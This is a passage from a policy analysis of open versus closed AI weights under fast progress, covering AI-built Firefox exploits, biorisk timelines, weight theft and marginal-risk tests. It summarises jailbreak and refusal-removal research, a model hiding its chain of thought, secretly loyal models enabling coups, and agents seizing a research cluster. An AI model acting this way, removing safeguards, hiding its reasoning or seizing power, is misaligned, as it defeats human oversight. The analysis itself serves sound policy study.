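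The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Many of the findings are minor, and some are wrong. When the lead developer of curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, examined five "confirmed" flaws in May, he found only one real flaw, of low severity. The figures also exclude flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products.

But people are still the bottleneck in fixing flaws, as Anthropic acknowledges. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The American government started a programme called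 Gold Eagle in July to coordinate repairs, and companies have set up at least five similar projects.

A fix protects nobody until people install it. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely. Hackaday reports that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply two of the most widely used versions of Linux, still listed theirs as vulnerable on 31 October. By then somebody was scanning the internet for exposed machines. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that organisations often have to test a patch before installing it, to avoid crashes, and that many patches require them to take a system offline. The blogger jyn adds in *a year to fix security* that patching Linux doesn't protect a power grid that runs a 2012 version of Windows, and that some critical systems need a technician on site.

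### The Firefox experiment

A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes the source code of its fixes before users receive them, which leaves an interval that security engineers call the patch gap. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested for Epoch AI whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

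The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox and up to 48 hours, with only the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. After an initial instruction, it worked without further help and chose which flaws to use, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

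The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including on early tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, which all failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed another, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

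Still, Mozilla's clean-up of Firefox was one of the most successful by any Glasswing partner. Six months later, GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download, broke into the browser repeatedly. The April fixes helped, since every flaw Mozilla removed was one fewer for GLM-5.3 to use. But once a capable model is public, defenders have much less time for each new fix. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to break in, while Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week.

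Closed models had already shown that this was coming. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches in tests. Criminals do not always need the best model. Digital Today cites a Google report that attackers exploited two flaws in other programs, one within 20 hours of disclosure and the other within 10.

In response, Mozilla plans to spread out some fixes so that attackers get fewer hints at once about flaws they could combine, according to Thomas in *Firefox*. It also now keeps some of its tests secret until users have the update.

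### Who benefits from an open model

Defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. A company under attack can run a model on its own machines to examine malicious code without sending stolen data to a supplier or risking that the supplier's safeguards will misclassify the investigation as an attack. Anthropic runs a verification programme that lifts some of Claude's restrictions for security professionals, but a company in the middle of an emergency may not have time to apply.

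There is less public evidence of criminals using open-weight models for serious attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, but these discussions don't show that anyone used it in an attack. In November, a group attacked a security company's decoy servers and installed a program that seemed to be written with AI, but Hackaday's account does not identify the model. Since developers can't see what people do with private copies, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

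Attackers have so far used few of the software flaws available to them. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026, only around 200 were on the American government's list of those under attack by November. A shortage of skilled labour is probably one reason, and cheap models could change that. According to jyn, *GLM-5.3-flash*, a smaller version that Z.ai released in September, runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and somebody has already published a copy with its refusals removed. The model's hacking ability is uncertain because nobody had published its scores on the main hacking tests when jyn wrote.

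Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find should favour defenders in the long run. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw the software's owner had missed. If a machine can find every flaw that people can, the owner can use it to find and remove them.

This seems right if models' abilities stay fixed, but they keep improving. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox. Two versions later, Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271. One model may miss many flaws that the next can find, so faster progress could repeatedly force defenders to start again before they finish.

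### Why biology is different

Dario Amodei argued in July 2026 that someone could weaponise a virus quickly, while defences against it would take years. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally fast, and they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, a vaccine effort that began when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would still be unfinished when an open-weight model gained the same ability.

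Other defences don't depend on knowing which virus is coming. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. Governments could extend screening or buy masks within months if they chose to. Broad vaccines need more research and might take much longer. Amodei's asymmetry is therefore strongest for medical treatments and weaker for measures that stop an attacker from getting materials or slow the spread of a disease.

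Even when a model can explain a procedure, a novice attacker also needs time to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. The best way to measure how much models help is an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. Leading companies have begun to run such trials, which Toner welcomes. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this ability had already begun.

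By that August, open-weight models were scoring within a few points of human experts on practical biology questions, so by that measure the buffer was nearly over. Yet a year later, Alexander was still describing even a small AI-assisted biological attack as a future event. Perhaps the tests overstate how much a novice can accomplish, or perhaps very few people want to try. If laboratory skill is the obstacle, better models might eventually remove it. If the obstacle is a lack of willing attackers, the risk could remain low for years until one person decides to try.

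### Alexander's case for waiting

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that opponents of open weights should wait for a first small disaster instead of campaigning for restrictions now. He thinks people resent making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but readily act, and often overreact, after one. A campaign now against a strong coalition of technology companies would use up political influence and probably fail. He would press for early action only where waiting for the first incident would be too late.

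He puts an AI takeover in that category, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't put hacking there, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, he expects the government to step in long before the internet collapses.

Biological attacks worry him more, though he notes that the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might kill two, and the government would then ban the models.

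This assumes that deadliness rises smoothly, but it might jump. Models might go from helping with anthrax letters to helping with a disease that spreads from person to person in a single generation, and such a disease can kill far more people. The government would also have to find out that AI was involved, which is harder when the attacker used a private copy.

Alexander expects aligned closed systems to have about six months to warn people about dangerous open ones. But if people act only after a disaster, they may not act on a warning, even from a very capable AI. The six months would help mainly if those systems, or the companies that run them, could strengthen defences without waiting for politicians.

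### What faster progress does to the warning

Alexander says the strongest counterargument to his own view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attacks while AI goes from doubling an attack's effects to multiplying them by a thousand.

Getting from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. The dates below assume that an attack becomes twice as deadly every time the frontier doubles, and that open-weight models always stay 4.4 months behind. Nobody has measured how the deadliness of attacks depends on AI, so the dates only illustrate the effect of speed.

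| Event | Frontier doubles every 5.5 months | Every 2.92 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model could make an attack 2 times as deadly | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Open-weight models match it | Month 4.4 | Month 4.4 | Month 4.4 |
| Best closed model could make an attack 1,000 times as deadly | Month 49 | Month 26 | Month 9 |
| Open-weight models match it | Month 54 | Month 31 | Month 13 |

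The lag is the same in every column, but the time between the first small harms from open-weight models and the largest ones falls from 49 months to 9. If the frontier doubles every month, it doubles more than four times during one lag, so defenders would have to prepare for several new dangers at once. Toner says she would not like society's chances if novel threats arrived together within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

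A small disaster also has to happen early enough for governments to respond. Suppose AI-assisted attacks occur at random, once a year on average, and governments need six months after the first one to stop further releases. The chance that they stop releases before open-weight models reach the 1,000-fold level is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*), where *t* is the interval in years minus the half year for the response.

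| Frontier doubles every | Chance of acting in time, one attack a year | Chance of acting in time, ten attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 97% | almost 100% |
| 2.92 months | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1 month | 22% | 92% |

Alexander's reply to this objection is that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. The last column supports him, since ten attacks a year would nearly restore the warning even in a very fast takeoff. He also thinks hacking alone will get people's attention, which is plausible, but a government alarmed by hacking might focus on computer security and do little about biological viruses.

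Acting in time would still not undo earlier releases, because everyone would keep the models already released. If the first attack came as soon as open-weight models could double its deadliness, public models six months later could multiply an attack's deadliness by about 4 at the slowest pace in the table and by 128 at the fastest. Waiting is therefore a reasonable gamble if progress is slow but a poor one in a fast takeoff, at least for biology.

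### Gaining more time

Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer: delay when an ability becomes widely available, or predict it earlier. Limiting access to a closed model can help delay availability, but Lawfare points out that it also delays the benefits and makes the developer's claims harder to check. The delay can also be shorter than planned. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks, two security firms used older open-weight models to get results comparable to some of Mythos Preview's.

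Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders early access. Axios reports that Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, which is about the average time it takes to patch one serious flaw and far too short to deal with thousands.

AI can also do more of the defensive work. In May, companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than the open-source projects did. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux for flaws and produced 948 working attacks that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. This cost roughly $1.2 million. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors fixed more than 100 flaws of the same kind. At that pace, they could fix 948 in about three months, which is less than the current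 lag. Getting the fixes onto every Linux computer would take longer.

Stronger defences can also gain time by raising the capability an attacker needs. If better-protected networks required a model eight times as capable, frontier capability would have to double three more times before an attack worked. That would take 16.5 months if it doubles every 5.5 months, but only 3 months if it doubles every month. The same security improvement therefore gains defenders much less time in a takeoff, and they would have to improve faster to keep the same margin.

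AI could help defenders with work that happens on computers, such as finding flaws and writing and testing repairs. It helps less where a hospital has to take its equipment out of use or a technician has to visit a substation. For this reason, jyn wants governments to pay for installing fixes and set deadlines for doing so, particularly in hospitals and local government. If progress continues at its recent pace, jyn expects an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027.

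## Would keeping weights closed be safer during a takeoff?

Closed weights would keep dangerous abilities away from most criminals during a takeoff, but a few executives and officials would still have them. If someone abuses a lead that grows slowly, rivals, courts and voters have time to respond, but in a takeoff they might not. Speed therefore strengthens the case against closed weights as well as the case against open ones. Publishing weights still might not help, because open models might be too far behind for anyone to use them to restrain those in the lead.

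### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain how AI could make it easier to seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, a coup would need far fewer people.

They think this could happen in several ways. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey him rather than the law. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it might stay loyal after an army or ministry adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

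Closed weights and rapid progress most directly increase the danger from one group having sole use of a model. A group with a four-month lead would have a model about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals' if frontier capability doubles every 5.5 months, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Many people see openness as the remedy for concentrated power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that companies which control access to AI start to act as its governors. Chatham House goes further and claims that only decentralised access can counter the concentration of power. That claim is too strong, because competition between closed companies can also limit a leader's power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar closed models in late 2026, and a closed rival a few weeks behind would restrain a leader better than an open model several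 months behind. But competition would no longer be a check if one company pulled well ahead, or if a government took control of them all.

### What outsiders cannot see

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing AI models before selling them, as developers tend to do, is not enough. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

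When a public model misbehaves, users notice and the company often improves it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such feedback, although it shapes the systems the public gets later. In a takeoff, even a few months' delay before release would leave the public judging AI by a much weaker model than the one the company was using.

Open weights wouldn't solve this by themselves, because a company can publish an old model and say nothing about its newest. Disclosure is a more direct remedy. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who oversees them. Developers could include some of this in the private periodic reports that new rules in California,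 New York and the European Union require. In a takeoff, though, a quarterly report might be badly out of date before the next one arrived.

### The June cut-off

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it within hours. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. The programmer Willison (2026) was using a script to check whether Fable 5 still answered, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm.

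Customers could hardly have planned for this, because the Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as exporting it. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department exempted selected "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. DW reports that it lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after imposing them.

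Anyone running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. Suppliers can also block particular uses. The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in after a commercial model's safeguards obstructed its investigation. Dependence on a supplier would matter more in a takeoff. Losing 19 days of progress would leave a customer about 8 per cent behind if capabilities doubled every 5.5 months, and about 35 per cent behind if they doubled monthly. A country that relied on foreign models might lose access to them during a takeoff, when it needed them most.

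But a downloaded substitute would be worse in a takeoff, since it would be several months old. Many hospitals and ministries could accept that, because they need a dependable model more than the best one. Anthropic's older closed models remained available in June, so most customers lost only the newest ones.

The June episode also shows why closure can be useful. The government believed two models were dangerous and was able to get them withdrawn within hours, which would have been impossible if their weights had been public. It is unclear whether the withdrawal was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the evidence was a narrow jailbreak that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also said governments should be able to block unsafe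 releases through a transparent legal process.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies published the letter on 24 July in response to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) counts 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, although they sell mostly closed models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, lists more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, Meta and SpaceX.

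The letter admits that nobody can recall published weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that they can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It doesn't discuss a takeoff, and mentions "self-improving models" only as something customers could own. The table covers how the letter's main claims would fare in a takeoff.

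| Claim in the letter | Slow progress | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights spread AI's benefits through competition | Open models a few months behind hold down prices | A much stronger closed model faces little competition |
| Open weights give customers control | A downloaded model stays useful for years | It still works, but is soon far behind |
| More people can find and fix flaws | Many findings also apply to the next models | Outsiders study models that the leader has long surpassed |
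| Relying on a few closed models is risky | Customers can change supplier after a failure | One failure could do great harm before they can |

A takeoff thus weakens the claims about what open models can do, but strengthens the warning about closed ones.

In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He considers it pointless to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he objects to the letter's confident claim that broad access helps people build safeguards and favours defenders. He would rather find out by testing, and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would need to agree.

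Amodei also fears concentrated power, but his main worry is an authoritarian state with the strongest AI. He argues that openness is irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to an army. His proposed limits on chip sales would hold back China, but they would also leave American companies with a larger share of the world's computing power, and something else would have to restrain those companies.

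Critics suspect Amodei of self-interest. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses him of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The signatories also have interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and many of the others sell cloud computing or build products on free models. These motives don't show whether either side's claims are true.

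### Should precaution keep open models behind?

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), technology policy writer Ben Brooks argues that uncertainty about the risks of open models does not alone justify restricting them. He saw American companies converging on a policy of releasing weights only for models weaker than their best. OpenAI, for example, released its open-weight gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept closed.

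Brooks accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one. But he argues that others besides developers can prevent harm. For example, banks can block payments, and companies that make DNA can screen orders. He also objects that rules about liability and licensing favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control access. He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when the evidence makes them confident of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Otherwise, he warns, people will have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism".

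In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That evidence is out of date, because GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on successive versions of Firefox. His main argument does not depend on it, however, because the danger of models being used for hacking need not justify restricting every powerful model.

A takeoff creates a harder problem for his standard. If confident evidence takes six months to gather, the frontier advances by a factor of about 2 with a 5.5-month doubling time, or 64 if it doubles monthly. Developers could publish several generations of models before regulators had enough evidence about the first. But the same uncertainty applies to closed development. If society should guard against unproven biological risks, it should also guard against the unproven risk of a seizure of power, which a rule that only restricts publication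 doesn't address.

Brooks would accept outside evaluations before release and a requirement to share the findings with government, so he and Amodei are closer on testing than one might expect from the argument about openness. They disagree more about who should have to prove their case when the results are unclear.

### What safety researchers need weights for

Researchers can study a model's answers through an ordinary service, but they need the weights to record its internal activity, or to alter part of that activity and see how the answer changes. With the weights, they can also retrain the model to test whether a safeguard lasts.

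*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of access to study 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. The researchers compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found a pattern that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing the pattern stopped most refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The finding helped explain why refusal training is so fragile, but it also gave people a cheap way to remove refusals.

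Researchers have found a weakness in leading closed models by studying weaker open ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate meaningless strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models too, though much less often on Claude.

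Slightly older models will therefore often be good enough for inventing methods and finding general weaknesses. They are less useful for studying problems that appear only in new models. For example, GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor could, and researchers can't fully study that ability in a model that lacks it. During a takeoff, many behaviours might be new in this way. Researchers would then need access to current weights, but the developer could provide that access on its own machines without publishing the weights. However, the developer would then choose who does the research. Konwinski objects to a system in which scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

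### Could open models restrain a leader?

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a six-month lead for aligned closed systems would limit the takeover threat from open models. A lead that large would probably also make open models a weak defence against a coup by whoever controlled the closed systems.

Open models could still help in more modest ways. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties could use them to analyse evidence without asking the leader's permission. The leader couldn't paralyse a country by switching off its AI. Because a downloaded model doesn't send data to its developer, protest organisers could use one without revealing their plans.

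Criminals can do harm with models well behind the frontier, so openness in a takeoff could spread misuse while doing less and less to balance power. As an invented example, suppose the chance that someone seizes power is 4 per cent if progress is slow, and open models halve it. In a fast takeoff, suppose the chance is 15 per cent, but open models reduce it by only a tenth. Openness would then prevent 2 percentage points of risk in the slow case and 1.5 in the fast one, even though the danger in the fast case is almost four times as great. A growing danger from closure therefore doesn't necessarily make openness a better remedy.

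The exception is if the leader publishes its newest weights as soon as it trains them. That would end its exclusive access, but it would carry all the risks of releasing an untested model. A leader planning to seize power would be very unlikely to do this voluntarily, so voluntary openness gives the least protection against such a leader, which is the most important case.

### Who gains power from open weights?

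CSET suggests that open models may reduce the concentration of power because more people can work with AI without relying on a few rich companies. Open weights do widen access, but few people who have them can afford the chips to run thousands of copies. More efficient software would let a citizen do more with one server, but a government with a thousand servers would gain by the same factor.

An ordinary person can already rent a stronger closed model than any they could download. Having the weights adds independence, since nobody can raise the price or close the account. The largest gains in power probably go to organisations that can afford to run thousands of copies but can't train a leading model, such as medium-sized states and large companies. Only some of them would be welcome counterweights to the leaders. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* expresses more concern about North Korea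 becoming able to kill billions of people than about terrorists. It also says that power grabs by AIs inside influential institutions are a greater danger than rogue open models, and that open models would ideally be a year or two behind the frontier.

Tech Policy Press notes that some people consider concentration inevitable because powerful models cost so much to build. Open weights can reduce that cost for users, but they do little to offset the advantage of being first if a takeoff makes the leader's newest model decisive.

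### If someone steals the weights

A company that keeps its weights closed may still lose them to theft, most likely by a state with skilled hackers, spies and perhaps enough chips to make full use of the model. Closed weights could then keep a dangerous ability from hospitals and small companies but not from the most capable attackers.

The risk of theft reduces the benefit of keeping weights closed, but mainly against states capable of stealing them. If a state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a model, publishing the weights raises its chance of having the model by only 20 percentage points. For a criminal gang that could not steal the model, or a hospital that wants it for defence, publication raises the chance from almost nothing to certainty. Theft is therefore a good reason not to rely on secrecy to stop powerful states, but a poor reason to give the weights to everyone.

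How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on its computing power. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee thinks a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. It would more likely use the model for its own hacking or research. During a takeoff, probably only a state whose computing power was a large fraction of the leader's could continue the leader's research.

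Public evidence about the security of weights is mostly indirect. No theft had been confirmed up to December 2025, but this is only weakly reassuring, because a successful spy would try to leave no trace. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents took over one of its research clusters. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that an outsider could do the same, because the agents started inside the company's systems.

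The size of the files gives some protection, because a large transfer out of a data centre may attract attention. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression weakens this protection. As an illustration, a thief who could send out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed would need 156 days to steal a model the size of Kimi K3, but only 16 if they could compress it tenfold. If frontier capability doubled every month, the stolen model would end up about 35 times less capable than the newest one in the first case, but only about 1.4 times less capable in the second.

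Ideas are harder to protect than weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a company can keep weights on guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, conversations and employees' heads. They found 44 ways such knowledge could leak. They extend an earlier RAND framework for weights, which matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker. The lower levels mostly involve ordinary good security practice. The top two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might need the state's help to reach those two levels.

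These measures can make it easier to seize power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that fewer people know the whole project. This makes a spy less useful, but it also leaves fewer employees able to recognise an abuse and object to it. A company or government that tightened security for a takeoff would need independent overseers with access to the project, because measures against theft could also prevent outside scrutiny.

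### Between open and closed

A developer can give outsiders some access to a model without publishing its weights. The options differ mainly in who can see or use the model and who can take that access away.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside auditors | A few investigators examine internal models, records and staff | Checking the developer's claims | The developer may control access and publication |
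| Vetted access | Selected organisations use a restricted model | Giving defenders a head start | The developer or government can favour its friends |
| Shared public control | Several public bodies decide together how to train or use the model | Preventing one person or group from commanding it | Agreement may be slow, and the bodies could abuse their joint power |

Auditors are the best answer to hidden internal models. In early 2026, METR assessed internal agents at four companies. The companies had to approve the release of non-public information, but METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any cases noted in its report. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testing before release may miss what a company does with a model internally, so auditors in a takeoff would need continuous access. They would also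 need a way to raise the alarm without the company's permission.

More auditors also mean more targets for thieves. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Vetted access can reach defenders much faster than an open release would, and it can be withdrawn if someone misuses it. But it does little to make users independent of whoever grants it. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That was a sensible priority for the United States, but it offered nothing to a foreign hospital. An independent body to choose who gets access, and a right of appeal for those refused, would help if they worked quickly enough.

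Shared public control addresses the danger of a coup most directly. Several institutions could each hold part of the authority to run or retrain the strongest model, so that no president or chief executive could redirect it alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend giving several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. The BigScience consortium showed that institutions can build a model together when it released BLOOM, a fully open language model, in July 2022. But a leading model now costs far more, and joint control would require governments to trust one another with something of great military value. They would have to negotiate this before a takeoff, because there might be no time once one of them was winning.

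## How should a release be judged while the frontier is moving?

No rule for judging open releases works well at every pace of progress. The most common standard is how much a release adds to the harm people could already do. When progress is fast, a series of models can each meet that standard but together add a great deal. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but it depends on tests that may come too late, and it restrains only the developers who are subject to it.

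### The marginal-risk test

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the test in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It takes one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
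4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats. They rated the marginal risk from finding software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable, because open models had made these much easier to produce and good defences were hard to find.

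The 2024 conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox make the second assumption doubtful, so the conclusion needs redoing. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that the test is not a complete rule for releases. It doesn't weigh the benefits of openness or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they left AI takeover out of their analysis.

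OpenAI used a comparison of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public. Even a gpt-oss version that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" danger level. On outside biology tests, the gpt-oss version scored about 3 to 5 points above an open model from DeepSeek. The paper called the marginal risk over existing open models "minimal", and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

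OpenAI had not given the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. The baseline also changed during the work, because two of the rivals came out after the outside tests had finished.

### How small steps add up

Suppose publicly available models create a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, and a rule permits any release that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points. Developers then release ten models that each add 0.4 points. Every release passes, but together they add 4 points, eight times the limit for a single release, and raise the annual chance of disaster to 5 per cent.

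This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "post-AI" baseline, since it includes the most dangerous models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, and would show the whole increase. The paper found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use.

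If one such release came every three months, the rise from 1 to 5 per cent would take two and a half years, and people might notice the trend. If one came every two weeks, the same rise would take five months. Fast progress can also make the test stricter, because models released at the same intervals would differ more. If capabilities doubled every month, a model published three months after the last would be eight times as capable and might well fail. But a developer could pass by releasing smaller improvements more often, or several developers could take turns releasing them.

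The test is weaker still if the baseline includes closed models. A developer that always stayed four months behind the closed frontier would never exceed that baseline, however dangerous its models became. Comparing an open model with a closed one makes sense only if criminals can get the same help from the closed one, for example by jailbreaking it.

Having more developers also makes each one's contribution look smaller. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The total chance of a disaster is 99.2 per cent. With one of them removed it would still be 96 per cent, so each could say it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

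### If others will raise the baseline anyway

Developers can reply that the baseline is in fact rising, and that if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding their own prevents little harm and gives up the benefits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allowed for competitors' models in their safety policies. OpenAI said in its policy that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

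The reply is correct about the effect of a single decision if the facts are right, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish those facts, because they rarely know enough about one another's models and safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. A single careless company could lead many others to lower their standards at once, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

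"Others will do it anyway" is also a forecast, and developers can make it come true. Two companies might each publish their model weights because they expect the other to. Moonshot's policy of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights has a similar weakness. If that frontier is set by open models, every release by a rival such as Z.ai lets Moonshot go further without breaking its policy.

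A current baseline is therefore right for estimating what a release would change, but not for deciding how much total risk society should accept. Somebody has to track total risk against a fixed starting point. This is probably a job for governments, because no single developer can control the total.

### Limits, delays and defences

Many leading developers have published policies that set fixed danger thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards or withholds the model. Unlike the bar in a marginal test, these thresholds don't rise when a rival releases a model.

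Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that thresholds should be lower for open weights than for closed ones. The framework, written jointly by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, would judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make from it. Developers would publish models in a green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in a yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in a red zone. The boundaries between zones depend partly on how much harm society can absorb at the time, which is sensible but leaves a lot to the developer's judgment.

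Tse and colleagues chose not to examine how open release affects loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that it makes the problem worse. This omission is serious if capabilities rise quickly, since nobody could shut down every copy of a published model.

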